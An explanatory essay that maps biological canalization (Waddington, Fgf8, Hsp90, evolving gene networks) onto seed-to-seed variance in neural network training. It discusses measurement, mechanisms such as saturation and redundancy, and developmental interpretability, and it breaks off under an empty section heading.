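# Canalization and developmental robustness as a model for reproducible neural network training

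## What canalization means, and how it maps onto a training run

Canalization is the tendency of a developing organism to reach the same form despite differences in its genes, its environment and chance events during growth. The British biologist Conrad Hal Waddington introduced the term in 1942. For example, two fruit flies from the same wild population carry different variants of many genes and grow up at slightly different temperatures, yet their wing veins form nearly the same pattern.

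A neural network also develops through a long process that involves chance. Training starts from random weights and takes examples in a random order, so training the same architecture twice on the same data produces two different networks. How much they differ, and in what ways, matters for predicting what a network will learn. Waddington's concept helps with that question because biologists have spent about eighty years debating what it means for development to be repeatable and how to measure it.

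### Waddington's observation

Waddington and other geneticists of his day knew that the wild type of a species, the form usual in nature, "is much less variable in appearance than the majority of mutant races" (1942). In *The Developmental-Genetics of Canalization* (2019), Hallgrimsson, Green and colleagues quote this line and count the extra variability of mutants as the most general and convincing evidence that canalization exists. A mutation that harms the wing, for example, often not only shifts the average but also widens the spread, even among animals with the same genes. Waddington inferred that normal development must hold variation down. In *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* (1953), he argued that natural selection leads development to produce more or less normal organs even when the genes or the surroundings are slightly abnormal.

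Later measurements support his claim, though not for every mutation. Hallgrimsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nematode worms in which mutations raised the variance of traits about as much as they changed the averages, and a zebrafish mutation that sharply increases both the differences between fish and the asymmetry within each fish. Their own group studied mice of 62 genotypes, with all mice of the same genotype genetically identical, and found that the amount of variation within a genotype is partly heritable. This design resembles training many networks from one specification, measuring how much they differ, and then repeating the process with another specification.

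Waddington used "canalization" to describe both the stability of a cell's fate and the similarity of grown individuals in a population. To illustrate the first, he pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling down a hillside of branching valleys, where steep walls return a nudged ball to its course. He thought the two were one phenomenon at different scales, but Hallgrimsson and colleagues see no evident link between the mechanisms that stabilize cell types and those that keep individuals alike. Biologists have defined the second sense precisely enough to measure it, while machine learning writers who borrow from Waddington mostly use the first.

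### Variation from what source?

*A population genetic theory of canalization* (Wagner, Booth and Bagheri-Chaichian, 1997) defines canalization as the suppression of phenotypic variation, meaning variation in an organism's observable traits. It distinguishes genetic canalization, which is insensitivity to mutations, from environmental canalization, which is insensitivity to surroundings. A possible human case of genetic canalization comes from a genome database that excludes people with severe childhood disease. In that database, 1,717 people, about 2.8 percent, still carried variants that geneticists associate with rare disorders. Some of those variants may be less harmful than thought, but Hallgrimsson and colleagues take such cases as a sign that other processes in the body offset the effect.

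Chance is a third source. Pélabon and colleagues (2010) reserve the term developmental stability for the buffering of random disturbances within a single individual's development. Biologists usually measure it by comparing repeated parts of the same body. A fly's left and right wings share the same genes and nearly the same environment, so small random differences between them reflect chance events during growth. An organism that is robust in one of these ways may not be robust in the others. Hallgrimsson and colleagues found no significant relationship between asymmetry within mice and variance among mice, though studies of other species have produced conflicting results.

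Plasticity is the tendency of a trait to change with the environment, and a reaction norm is the predictable curve that relates the two, such as wing size plotted against temperature. A trait can be both plastic and canalized, although many biologists have treated plasticity as the opposite of canalization. For example, the wings of a fly strain can shrink steadily as the temperature rises and still show almost no scatter at any given temperature. The Russian biologist Ivan Schmalhausen, who arrived at a similar idea independently of Waddington, wrote of the suppression of non-adaptive variation around the reaction norm, which allows the norm itself to slope.

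### A disposition and its measurement

Wagner and colleagues also pointed out that canalization is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, which exists whether or not anyone drops it. The variation a biologist observes in a population is different, because it depends on both how sensitive development is and how much disturbance occurred.

A simple model shows why the difference matters. Suppose a trait Y responds to a disturbance x in a straight line, Y = m + s·x, where m is the undisturbed value and s the sensitivity. Then

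Var(Y) = s² · Var(x).

Suppose one population has s = 1 and Var(x) = 4, and another has s = 2 and Var(x) = 1. Both have a trait variance of 4, but the first is more canalized because a given disturbance has half as much effect on its trait. Its trait varies as much as the second's only because its disturbances varied more. Hallgrimsson and colleagues conclude that canalization can be measured only by comparing the variances of two or more groups while holding equal the genetic differences within them, the environmental disturbances and any other known influence on the trait, such as age, sex or size.

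They also warn that canalization is an abstraction from patterns in data, so attributing low variance to canalization only classifies the case and doesn't explain why development damps variation. Likewise, calling neural network training canalized wouldn't explain why it might damp variation.

### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. In a language model, the function takes text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training usually starts with random weights and adjusts them to improve the predictions (Trott, *How a model got its weights*, 2026).

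The loss is a number that measures how bad the predictions are. Gradient descent lowers it in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest) and moves the weights a little the other way:

new weights = old weights − η · gradient,

where η is the learning rate. A hyperparameter is any setting, like η, that the trainer picks and that gradient descent does not itself adjust. The recipe is everything the trainer chooses, which takes in the architecture (how the parts of the network connect), the data, the optimizer (the exact rule for turning gradients into steps) and the hyperparameters. A run is one execution of a recipe from start to finish.

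*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes an ordinary training recipe. The model makes one pass through a public collection of web text, 16 sequences at a time, for 272,687 steps. The learning rate rises for 2,000 steps to a peak of 0.0003, then falls to a tenth of that. The recipe doesn't specify the initial weights or the order of the batches. Those come from a random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. Researchers can also use separate seeds for the initial weights and the data order.

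Large models are usually trained in two stages. Pretraining is the long first stage on broad data, and fine-tuning is a shorter stage that continues from the pretrained weights on narrower data. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. A trainer who also saves the state of the optimizer and of the random number generator can resume the run from that point as if it had never stopped, or fork it into several continuations, which an embryologist can't do with an embryo.

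### The mapping

The correspondence between the two fields runs as follows.

| Development | Training |
|---|---|
| Genotype and environment together | Recipe |
| One individual | One run |
| Genetically identical individuals in the same surroundings | Runs of one recipe with different seeds |
| Developmental noise | Seed, and nondeterminism in the hardware |
| Trait | Any measured property of the trained network |

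Hardware belongs in the table because training runs with the same seed can still produce different results. Processors add up many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change between runs, which changes how the results are rounded.

The mapping is a convention, and parts of it are open to dispute. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022) propose a closely related mapping in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*. They use "development" for the whole conversion of an algorithm's written description into a trained model, including the programming. They treat the weights as the body and a classifier's input-output behavior as its phenotype. They place hyperparameters under "genetic" control when scientists set them by hand, and under developmental control when an automatic search sets them. In the table above, development starts later, when the code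 is finished, so two laboratories that program the same published method differently have two recipes.

Training data are hard to place in this mapping. They resemble environment because they come to the network from outside while it develops, as food and temperature come to an embryo. But the trainer selects them in advance, copies them exactly from run to run and passes them on to the next recipe, more faithfully than any animal inherits its surroundings. Kaznatcheev and Kording borrow an idea from developmental biology that makes the classification matter somewhat less: the cue that switches a developmental process may come from a gene, another process or the environment, and the process works the same way. The content of the data still has to be distinguished from its order, because using a different collection of text changes the recipe, while reordering the same collection is noise.

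The biological terms also leave some training cases unclear. Pélabon and colleagues would class the buffering of pure chance, which includes an unlucky seed, as developmental stability rather than canalization. The broader usage, in which canalization covers every source of disturbance, is more practical for training, as long as one always names the source.

### The working definition

For a trait Y and a fixed distribution of perturbations P, recipe A is more canalized than recipe B if

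Var(Y | A, P) < Var(Y | B, P).

To apply it, a researcher chooses which disturbances to count, such as ten random seeds, trains ten networks with each recipe, measures the same trait in all twenty and compares the two variances. P must be the same for both recipes. If the runs of A differ only in data order while those of B also differ in initial weights, the comparison has the same fault as that of the two populations in the straight-line model. Plasticity is separate from canalization. For example, a higher learning rate that lowers every run's accuracy by five points changes the average substantially but leaves the variance between seeds unchanged.

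When the trait is accuracy, which cannot exceed 100 percent, a recipe that averages 99 percent has little room to vary. If its variance is smaller than that of a recipe averaging 60 percent, the ceiling may explain more of the difference than anything in training does.

Under this definition, no recipe is canalized in general, and *Physics of Language Models* (2025) shows why the definition should work this way. The experiment used eight seeds to train models with 1.3 billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on many standard tests varied greatly from seed to seed, and substantial variation remained when the data order stayed fixed and only the initial weights changed. Accuracy was relatively stable on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the plausible continuation of a short passage, as was perplexity on Wikipedia text (the exponential of the average loss per token; lower is better).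 Judged by perplexity alone, the runs would have looked nearly interchangeable. Some of the contrast may come from the tests, since a test with few questions gives a noisier score, but a biologist would expect traits to differ in sensitivity.

A single behavior can also be more canalized in some respects than in others. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) produced the PolyPythias, 45 language model runs that cover nine new seeds at each of five sizes. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses nine variants of the 160-million-weight model to study a temporary dip in accuracy to below chance on a task with a repeated name. Three of the variants change the whole seed, three only the data order and three only the initial weights. The dip appears in all nine, but accuracy at the bottom ranges from 14.7 to 36.3 percent. So the existence of the dip looks canalized against all three disturbances,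 and its depth much less so. Three runs of each kind are too few to tell which disturbance changes the depth most.

Variance also doesn't show how results are distributed. *Through the Looking Glass* ran its recipe with eight seeds. Five runs ended with perplexities between 19.0 and 19.7, while the other three finished at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The standard deviation of all eight is about 7, and eight runs spaced evenly between 13 and 33 would have the same standard deviation, though their results would be distributed very differently. Among the five good runs, the standard deviation is below 0.4. Reporting how many runs failed and how much the rest vary is more informative than reporting either standard deviation alone. Two tight clusters far apart can also have the same variance as one loose cluster, but a researcher would look for a point where training splits into two outcomes in the first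 case and for diffuse noise in the second.

### Development and evolution in the study of training

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, found such a fork. Her 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, criticizes much of the research into how networks work internally for examining only the finished model. She compares this to explaining an animal without its evolutionary history. Like the human body with its tailbone, a trained network may contain vestigial structures, which were useful early in training but are idle by the end.

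Her worked example concerns text classifiers that she and her coauthors fine-tuned repeatedly with different seeds. The resulting models fell into distinct clusters, and a model's cluster predicted how it would generalize. Training might have taken the runs into separate low-loss regions, where they stayed, or one cluster might have contained slower runs on their way to the better one. A variance computed at the final step could not have distinguished these possibilities, but checkpoints mostly did. Models near the center of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some others crossed to the better cluster.

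In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra gives another reason for repeated runs. If an internal structure and a behavior rise and fall together across many seeds, with everything else equal, they are probably connected. This method depends on variation between runs, so it is least useful for the most canalized traits. Her essay never uses the word canalization, and it draws more comparisons with evolution than with the growth of an individual.

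Developmental interpretability takes the growth of an individual organism as its model. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, defines it as the study of how a network's mechanisms form, change and stabilize during training, and compares it to embryology. The approach has since become a regular part of the field; *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats learning dynamics as something to explain in their own right and cites Saphra for the idea. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, appeal to Waddington directly. They observe that no two cells are exactly alike, yet cells of one type pass through the same stages, and they ask whether networks do too. They found distinct stages in small models, but their language results come from a single seed, so those results cannot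 show that different runs share the stages. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared four seeds of a similar small model and described a "body plan" whose overall structure was remarkably similar in all four.

The word "canalization" itself appears less often. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) uses it for artificial evolution, with no gradient descent. *A Waddington landscape for prototype learning in generalized Hopfield networks* (Boukacem, Leary and colleagues, 2023) applies it to gradient training. The network in that paper classifies handwritten digits by comparing them with a set of internal memories. One hyperparameter controls how sharply the network responds to a close match. At a high setting, the memories start out nearly identical, all resembling a 1, and then split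 in sequence into the other digits. The order of the splits is largely reproducible from one simulation to the next. At a low setting, the memories drift apart with no such order. Boukacem and colleagues use "canalized" mainly to describe how many memories inside one network follow a common path before they separate. This is how Waddington used the term for cell fates, with memories in place of cells, though the reproducible order is also evidence about separate runs.

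Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, also cite Waddington for the term. In grokking, a network first fits its training examples, performs at chance on new ones for a long time, and then rather suddenly generalizes. During the delay, Lin and Wang briefly raised or lowered the weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights toward zero, then restored it and continued training. They did this from 23,926 starting points in 70 runs, all chosen because they showed the typical grokking pattern on small artificial tasks. An early pulse could send a run to a solution separated from the undisturbed one by a region of high loss. Late in the delay, the solution was canalized against these pulses, with almost no such barrier between the disturbed and undisturbed solutions. The timing of generalization was not canalized, since a stronger increase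 in weight decay made it happen earlier and a stronger decrease made it happen later.

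## How development damps variation

Some biologists explain canalization by dedicated buffers, molecules such as the protein Hsp90 that reduce variation in many traits at once. Others think variation shrinks as a side effect of ordinary development, in which responses level off, parts duplicate one another's functions, and reactions correct each other. Both can be true of the same animal, but Hallgrimsson and colleagues expect these ordinary features to be the more general explanation. The features are also easier to look for in neural networks, because they depend on mathematical relationships rather than on a particular molecule.

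### Responses that level off

Many biological responses saturate. For example, a cell has a limited number of receptors for a signal, so once the signal occupies most of them, adding more signal has little effect.

Let x be the amount of some developmental factor, with mean μ, and let y = f(x) be the trait that results. If x stays close to μ, a straight line approximates the curve there:

f(x) ≈ f(μ) + f'(μ) · (x − μ),

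where f'(μ) is the slope of the curve at the mean. The term f(μ) is constant and adds nothing to the variance, which leaves

Var(y) ≈ f'(μ)² · Var(x).

This is the earlier straight-line model with the local slope in place of the fixed sensitivity s. Two populations with the same curve and the same noise in x can now differ in canalization, because their averages lie on different parts of the curve.

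Take the S-shaped curve

y = x⁴ / (x⁴ + 0.4⁴),

which starts at 0, reaches half its maximum at x = 0.4 and levels off near 1. Its slope is 4 · 0.4⁴ · x³ / (x⁴ + 0.4⁴)². Suppose x has a standard deviation of 0.05. At x = 1 the slope is about 0.1, so the standard deviation of y is about 0.005. At x = 0.4 the slope is 2.5 and the standard deviation of y is about 0.125. The same input noise has some 25 times the effect on the standard deviation, and more than 600 times the effect on the variance.

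The approximation fails if the curve bends a lot within the range of the noise. A more general version, by the biologist Michael Morrissey, replaces the slope at the mean with the average slope over all the values that x takes.

### The Fgf8 experiment

Green, Fish and colleagues (2017), in *Developmental nonlinearity drives phenotypic robustness*, tested Morrissey's formula on the faces of mice. The gene Fgf8 produces a signaling protein that the face needs to form properly. They combined altered versions of the gene to produce mice of nine genotypes, whose average Fgf8 expression (the amount of RNA made from the gene) ranged from 14 to 110 percent of normal. They scanned 156 embryos and 187 newborns and recorded each face as a set of three-dimensional landmarks, 38 for an embryo and 76 for a newborn.

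Average face shape changed little as long as the gene's expression stayed above about 40 percent of normal. Below that level, small further losses changed the face sharply. Variance among mice of the same genotype also stayed roughly level down to 40 percent and then rose steeply. One group of embryos didn't fit the pattern, probably because their version of the gene had switched off only about a day before the scan. By birth, that group was more variable too.

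The curve that Green and colleagues fitted has the form

z = L − (L − L₀) · e^(−kx),

where z is a score for face shape, x is Fgf8 expression as a fraction of normal, L is the plateau and L₀ is the shape at zero expression. For the embryos k was about 5.3, which makes the slope at 20 percent expression roughly 70 times the slope at 100 percent. The curve accounted for 54 percent of the variance in the score among embryos and 84 percent among newborns. These figures flatter the curve somewhat, because the score includes only the part of face shape that tracks Fgf8. Fgf8 expression accounted for 7 percent of all shape variation in embryos and 16 percent in newborns. The rise in variance below 40 percent doesn't depend on the score, since Green and colleagues measured it over the whole face.

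A rival explanation is that a shortage of Fgf8 disrupts other genes, and this disruption makes the faces vary. If so, gene expression should vary more among animals with low Fgf8 than among other animals. Green and colleagues found no such increase in the expression of Fgf8 or the genes it regulates, and genetic differences within the groups didn't explain the pattern either. Their survey of all genes used only 18 samples, so it could have missed a modest increase, but the curve explains the result without one.

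The experiment also helps explain why Fgf8 is missing from most lists of genes that account for ordinary differences in face shape, even though a face can't develop normally without it. Most animals are on the plateau, where differences in Fgf8 expression are cryptic variation, which has no visible effect until conditions change. Similarly, a hyperparameter could be essential to a result yet explain little of the difference between runs within the range that trainers normally use.

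### Redundancy

Suppose a trait is the average of n inputs, each with variance σ². If the inputs vary independently, the variance of the average is

Var(y) = σ² / n,

so a hundred inputs cut the standard deviation to a tenth. If every pair of inputs has a correlation ρ, the formula becomes

Var(y) = σ² · [1/n + (1 − 1/n) · ρ].

As the number of inputs n grows, the variance of their average approaches ρσ² rather than zero, where σ² is the variance of each input and ρ is the correlation between any two. With ρ = 0.3, averaging ten inputs leaves 37 percent of the original variance, and averaging a thousand still leaves 30 percent.

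The sepals of Arabidopsis, the small leaf-like organs that enclose its flower buds, show both cases. Normal sepals reach a uniform size although their cells grow at fluctuating rates. *ROS inhibits microtubule dynamics and cell growth heterogeneity during Arabidopsis sepal morphogenesis* attributes this to averaging, because the fluctuations are uncorrelated across the tissue and over time. In the ftsh4 mutant, growth rates vary less from cell to cell, yet whole sepals vary more in size and shape. *Robust organ size in Arabidopsis is primarily governed by cell growth* describes patchy growth in the mutant that does not average out. The formula gives this result if the mutation lowers σ² but raises ρ enough to outweigh that reduction.

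An organism can lower the correlation by using separate sources. Krüppel, a gene that fly embryos need to form the thorax, has two enhancers, which are stretches of DNA where regulatory proteins attach and switch the gene on. Different proteins activate each enhancer. In *Shadow enhancers can suppress input transcription factor noise through distinct regulatory logic* (2020), Waymack, Fletcher and colleagues filmed the enhancers' activity in live embryos. When both copies of the chromosome in a nucleus carried the same enhancer, the activity of the two copies was more than twice as correlated as when each carried a different one. The natural pair of enhancers also produced less noise than two copies of either one. Each of these arrangements had two enhancers, so their number can't explain the natural pair's advantage. A simulation by Waymack and colleagues showed that separate inputs are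 enough to explain it.

A second enhancer doesn't always help filter noise. *Mitotic reactivation and transcriptional bursting govern transcriptional noise* also examined fly embryos and found that two overlapping enhancers filtered noise no better than one at either of the two sites measured.

### Feedback

Feedback corrects a deviation after it arises. In the simplest case, each step removes a fixed fraction k of the remaining deviation, so an initial deviation d shrinks to (1 − k) · d after one step and (1 − k)² · d after two. With k = 0.5, four steps shrink the deviation to a sixteenth of its original size.

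Surkova, Spirov and colleagues (2009), in *Canalization of Gene Expression in the Drosophila Blastoderm*, measured how much variation is damped in the early fly embryo. The protein Bicoid is most concentrated at the head end and thins out toward the tail. It activates the gene hunchback, whose expression stops at a sharp border near the middle of the egg. If Bicoid alone set this border, it would lie wherever Bicoid fell below some fixed concentration. That position varies between embryos with a standard deviation of 4.6 percent of egg length in preserved tissue and about 2 percent in live embryos, where the measurement adds less error. The actual border varies by only about 1 percent.

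Two other genes, Krüppel and knirps, make the correction by repressing hunchback. Hunchback represses knirps in return. Extra Bicoid moves the border toward the tail, where stronger repression limits the shift. Surkova and colleagues built a mathematical model of these interactions and ran it with the Bicoid profiles of 88 real embryos. The simulated border varied by 1.3 percent of egg length, and by 4.3 percent when they turned off the other genes' influence on hunchback.

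In real embryos that lacked both Krüppel and knirps, the border's standard deviation was 2.2 percent, against 1.1 percent in normal embryos of the same age. The higher figure is close to the variation of Bicoid in live embryos, as one would expect if losing both genes had removed the whole correction. Losing only one of them didn't increase the variation, so the feedback works with either gene alone.

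A companion paper, *Canalization of Gene Expression and Domain Shifts in the Drosophila Blastoderm*, describes the correction in terms of attractors, states that a system approaches from many different starting points. Gradient descent also corrects deviations, but only those that affect the loss, so two runs can stay different in ways that leave the loss unchanged.

### A model of an evolving gene network

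These mechanisms explain how development can damp variation, but not how organisms came to have them. Andreas Wagner studied that question in *Does Evolutionary Plasticity Evolve?* (1996) by simulating the evolution of small gene networks. (He is not the Wagner whose 1997 definition of canalization appears above.) *Wagner's Canalization Model* (Huerta-Sanchez and Durrett, 2006) describes his original model step by step.

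Each individual has N genes, and each gene is either on (+1) or off (−1). A matrix of weights W represents the genotype. The weight w_ij is the effect of gene j on gene i, positive if j activates i and negative if j represses it. Development starts from a fixed pattern of on and off genes and repeatedly applies the rule

s_i(t + 1) = sign( Σ_j w_ij · s_j(t) ).

Each gene turns on if the weighted sum of the influences on it is positive and off if the sum is negative. If the resulting pattern of gene activity stops changing, that pattern is the phenotype. If it cycles forever, development has failed and the individual leaves no offspring.

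For example, two genes might both start on, with weights of 0.6 and 0.3 acting on gene 1 and −0.4 and 0.5 acting on gene 2. The totals are 0.9 and 0.1, so both genes stay on and development is stable. A mutation that changes the −0.4 to −0.7 makes gene 2's total −0.2, so gene 2 turns off and stays off, producing a new phenotype. If a mutation instead changes the 0.5 to −0.8, gene 2 represses itself when it is on and turns back on when it is off, so it never settles. Mutation is less likely to switch gene 1 off because its total is far from zero. This is an extreme form of saturation, because the response is flat everywhere except at the threshold.

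Few random networks meet the stability requirement. When Huerta-Sanchez and Durrett generated a million random matrices, 22.5 percent of the four-gene networks reached a fixed pattern, compared with 7.1 percent of the ten-gene networks.

*Waddington's canalization revisited* (Siegal and Bergman, 2002) replaced the on/off step with a steep S-shaped curve and evolved populations of 500 ten-gene networks for 400 generations. Each population began as copies of a single stable network. Offspring inherited each row of their matrix from one of two parents at random, and occasionally a weight mutated to a new random value. Offspring that failed to settle within 100 steps of development died.

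To measure canalization, they replaced one nonzero weight in a network with a random number, ran development again and computed the distance between the old and new phenotypes,

D = Σ_i (s_i − s_i′)² / (4N).

When genes are fully on or off, D is the fraction of genes that changed. D was averaged over ten trials for each of the 500 networks. A lower average means a more canalized population.

When Siegal and Bergman selected strongly for a particular phenotype, sensitivity to mutation fell within a few generations. It fell about as fast under weaker selection. It also fell when they stopped selecting for a particular phenotype and accepted every stable network equally. The phenotypes then drifted far from the founder's, but each new phenotype became harder for a mutation to disturb.

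The number of connections also affected how sensitive networks were to mutation. Siegal and Bergman compared networks in which 14.4, 40 or 75 percent of the possible weights were nonzero, with 100 simulations of each. After 400 generations, the most connected networks were the least sensitive. This robustness had evolved, since equally dense random networks weren't especially robust. In the 75 percent networks, the share of mutations that left development stable rose from 73 to 95 percent.

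### Did selection produce canalization?

Waddington attributed canalization to stabilizing selection, which favors individuals close to an intermediate optimum. If flies with unusual wings leave fewer offspring, a gene that reduces the effect of other mutations on the wing should spread. The gene's advantage lasts only while there are harmful differences to buffer. Siegal and Bergman point to this limit in the 1997 model by Wagner, Booth and Bagheri-Chaichian. In that model, stronger stabilizing selection keeps increasing canalization against the environment, but increases it against mutations only up to a point, because very strong selection removes the genetic variation that makes buffering useful.

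Robustness to mutation could still be a by-product of robustness to other disturbances. In the simulations of *How is gene-regulatory evolution affected by cell-to-cell variability?* (2026), gene networks that evolved under noise also became more robust to mutation. One interpretation in the paper is that noise favors networks whose interactions push in the same direction, and a single mutation can't easily overturn many aligned interactions.

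Siegal and Bergman's result suggests that canalization can arise more simply, from the need to complete development at all. Their model still includes some selection, since unstable networks die. Huerta-Sanchez and Durrett attribute the effect to robust networks having more surviving offspring, because fewer of their mutants fail. Over time the population moves away from the edge of the stable region, where a single mutation can be fatal. But unequal numbers of offspring can't be the whole explanation, because canalization still evolved when Siegal and Bergman let every chosen pair keep reproducing until it had a stable offspring.

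Siegal and Bergman concede that it is hard to imagine a natural situation in which development must be stable but its outcome doesn't matter. They argue that biologists shouldn't assume stabilizing selection produced a canalized trait without evidence that it did. This seems right, because a simulation can show that requiring stable development is enough to produce canalization, but not that this was the cause in any real animal.

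It is less certain how far the model generalizes. *Why and how genetic canalization evolves in gene regulatory networks* (Rünneburger and Le Rouzic, 2016) used a version in which gene expression varies continuously from 0 to 1. In its simulations, the density of connections had little effect on canalization, and the rate and size of mutations had much more. In the standard setup, two of six genes were selected for an expression level of 0.5. After 10,000 generations, a typical mutation still shifted the expression of those two genes by about 0.08, but shifted that of the unselected genes by only about 0.004. Selection for fully on or fully off genes produced strong canalization. A gene at an extreme can accumulate more activators or repressors than it needs to stay there, so losing one makes little difference, whereas a gene at 0.5 is on the steep part of its response curve, where small changes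 in regulation shift expression more. Earlier models mostly had on/off genes, so they probably made canalization seem to evolve more readily than it does.

The biological experiments fit the intrinsic view, in which canalization is a by-product of normal development, but they don't rule out a role for selection. The repression that steadies the hunchback border also positions it, so the fly needs no separate buffer there. But Green and colleagues note that the shape of a response curve may be heritable and could evolve under stabilizing selection, although nobody has demonstrated this in nature.

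On the intrinsic view, low variance between neural network training runs wouldn't show that anyone had selected for it. Trainers do discard recipes whose runs diverge, much as gene networks that never reach a stable state are excluded from the model. The remaining recipes might also tolerate other disturbances, though simulations of gene networks can't establish that.

### Canalization in evolved images

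Picbreeder is a website where visitors evolve pictures by choosing the ones they like. The program mutates and combines the chosen pictures to make the next generation. The site has no overall goal, and visitors can continue from one another's published images. Each picture's genome is a small network that takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its color.

*The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*, by Joost Huizinga, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune, examines 13 of these genomes. The researchers varied one connection weight at a time and described what changed in the picture. In an image called Spotlight Casting Shadow, some connections altered only the object, only its shadow or only the spotlight. Others resized the object and the shadow together, as if the object cast the shadow. In Dolphin, however, most connections changed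 the eye, snout, head and water at once.

Huizinga, Stanley and Clune use "canalization" to mean that a genome resists some kinds of change, which leaves other kinds more likely. Their example is human leg length, which varies between people but seldom differs much between one person's two legs. Under the working definition given earlier, the difference between a person's two legs is canalized, and their shared length is much less so.

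Huizinga, Stanley and Clune found some canalization in all 13 images, and it could last. One connection controlled the keyhole in a picture of a doorknob, then the size of the object in Spotlight Casting Shadow 61 generations later, and the size and shape of a standing man 35 generations after that. They suggest that the lack of a fixed goal helped. Visitors with changing tastes tend to keep images in which a whole feature changes in a coordinated way, while selection toward a single target image rewards many small, separate corrections.

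The evidence for this is limited. People judged what each connection did, and the researchers checked these labels against those of independent raters for only one genome. Across 9,585 genomes, the more modular ones, whose connections divide more cleanly into groups, had more published descendants, but the correlation was only 0.026. The link between modular structure and canalization also rests mainly on individual examples, because the researchers had no automatic way to measure canalization in a picture.

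## Hsp90 and the problem of recognizing a buffer

Biologists have studied Hsp90 more than any other proposed buffer. It is a chaperone, a protein that helps other proteins fold. A protein is a chain of amino acids that must fold into a particular shape to work, and heat can unfold it. Chaperones bind to unfolded proteins and keep them from clumping.

Rutherford, Hirate and Swalla (2007), in *The Hsp90 Capacitor, Developmental Remodeling, and Evolution*, also describe a more specialized role for Hsp90. In an unstressed cell, it works mostly on a set of "client" proteins, many of which carry signals during development. It keeps a client almost folded until a signal arrives and the client can finish folding. Hsp90 makes up as much as 1 to 2 percent of a cell's soluble protein, yet in fruit flies, losing one of the gene's two working copies seriously weakens many of these signals. The flies usually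 still survive and reproduce. Severe stress has a similar effect on these signals, because damaged proteins occupy the Hsp90 that the clients need.

The biologist Susan Lindquist called Hsp90 a capacitor, after the electronic component that stores charge and can release it suddenly. In an interview with Gitschier, *A Flurry of Folding Problems* (2011), she explained that Hsp90 lets organisms accumulate cryptic variation until stress releases it. If some of the released traits happen to suit the stressful conditions, selection can favor them when the usual form may be doing badly.

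Hsp90 could hide a genetic variant in two ways. In what Rutherford and colleagues call direct buffering, the variant protein is itself unstable and needs Hsp90 to fold properly. In indirect buffering, which they think is often at work, the variant protein doesn't need Hsp90 but acts in the same pathway as a client, a protein that does. For example, a fly might carry a variant that slightly weakens one step of a signaling pathway. As long as the client works at full strength, the signal is still strong enough for a normal eye to develop. When Hsp90 runs short, the client weakens too, and the combined loss deforms the eye.

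### The fly and plant experiments

In 1998 Suzannah Rutherford and Lindquist crossed flies that had one defective copy of Hsp83, the fly gene for Hsp90, with flies from standard laboratory strains. In *These 'master' proteins protect us from deadly mutations*, Ball (2026) reports that about 1.7 percent of the flies from these crosses had developmental defects. Some had no eyes, and others had deformed abdomens or misshapen legs and wings. The kind of defect depended on the strain, which suggests that each strain carried its own hidden variants. Flies with normal Hsp90 genes also developed defects when the researchers fed them geldanamycin, a drug that inhibits the protein.

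Rutherford and Lindquist then bred from the abnormal flies. According to *Hsp90 Inhibitors and the Reduction of Anti-Cancer Drug Resistance*, nearly all the flies were abnormal after several generations, even when Hsp90 worked normally again. Carey, Gorman and Rutherford (2006), in *Modularity and Intrinsic Evolvability of Hsp90-Buffered Change*, followed lines that began with one deformed-eyed male and three or four unaffected females. The Hsp90 mutation disappeared from these lines, but the deformity persisted. The deformity became even more common when the researchers crossed Hsp90 mutations back in, so normal Hsp90 had still been hiding some variants.

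Arabidopsis seedlings given Hsp90 inhibitors also showed a wide range of abnormalities. According to *Modifiers of the Genotype–Phenotype Map* (2016), biologists at first took such results to mean that Hsp90 is a buffer that suppresses the effects of genetic variation across the whole genome.

Critics objected that the released traits were monstrous and could never help an animal in nature. Carey and colleagues tested part of this objection by comparing three fly lines selected for the eye deformity with three selected against it. Between 28 and 52 percent of flies in the first group had deformed eyes, compared with about 1 percent or less in the second. The two groups did not differ measurably in survival, fertility, lifespan or competition with wild-type flies. All six lines also carried a mutation that impairs vision, which could have hidden a disadvantage of the deformity. Carey and colleagues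 could not imagine an environment in which the deformed eyes would be useful.

### Which traits does Hsp90 steady?

Milton, Ulane and Rutherford (2006), in *Control of Canalization and Evolvability by Hsp90*, measured how Hsp90 affects variation in ordinary traits, which counting abnormal flies doesn't show. They used flies from nine genetic backgrounds sampled from a wild population. In each background they compared 50 males that had one defective copy of the Hsp90 gene to 50 otherwise nearly identical males that had two normal copies, for a total of 450 flies in each group.

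Almost every fly has four large bristles on the scutellum, a small plate at the back of the thorax. With normal Hsp90, 8 of the 450 flies had a different number, and with reduced Hsp90, 35 did. The defective Hsp90 gene also increased variation in the number of bristles on the thorax. It had little effect on variation in wing size or in several bristle counts that normally differ from fly to fly. So Hsp90 mainly stabilized traits that normally vary little.

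Reducing Hsp90 could also make abnormalities less common. In one genetic background, 10 percent of flies with normal Hsp90 had an abnormal number of scutellar bristles, but only 2 percent of those with reduced Hsp90 did. Milton and colleagues explain this with thresholds. Suppose a fly grows four bristles whenever a developmental signal lies between a lower and an upper limit. Reducing Hsp90 weakens the signal, which pushes some flies below the lower limit but brings flies with an overactive signal back into the normal range. Between the limits, changes in the signal don't change the number of bristles. This is a form of saturation, which can damp variation without a dedicated buffer.

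Milton and colleagues doubt that Hsp90 evolved to canalize development. Its effect depended on the trait and the genetic background, and wing symmetry stayed tightly controlled whether or not Hsp90 was reduced.

### Other effects of losing Hsp90

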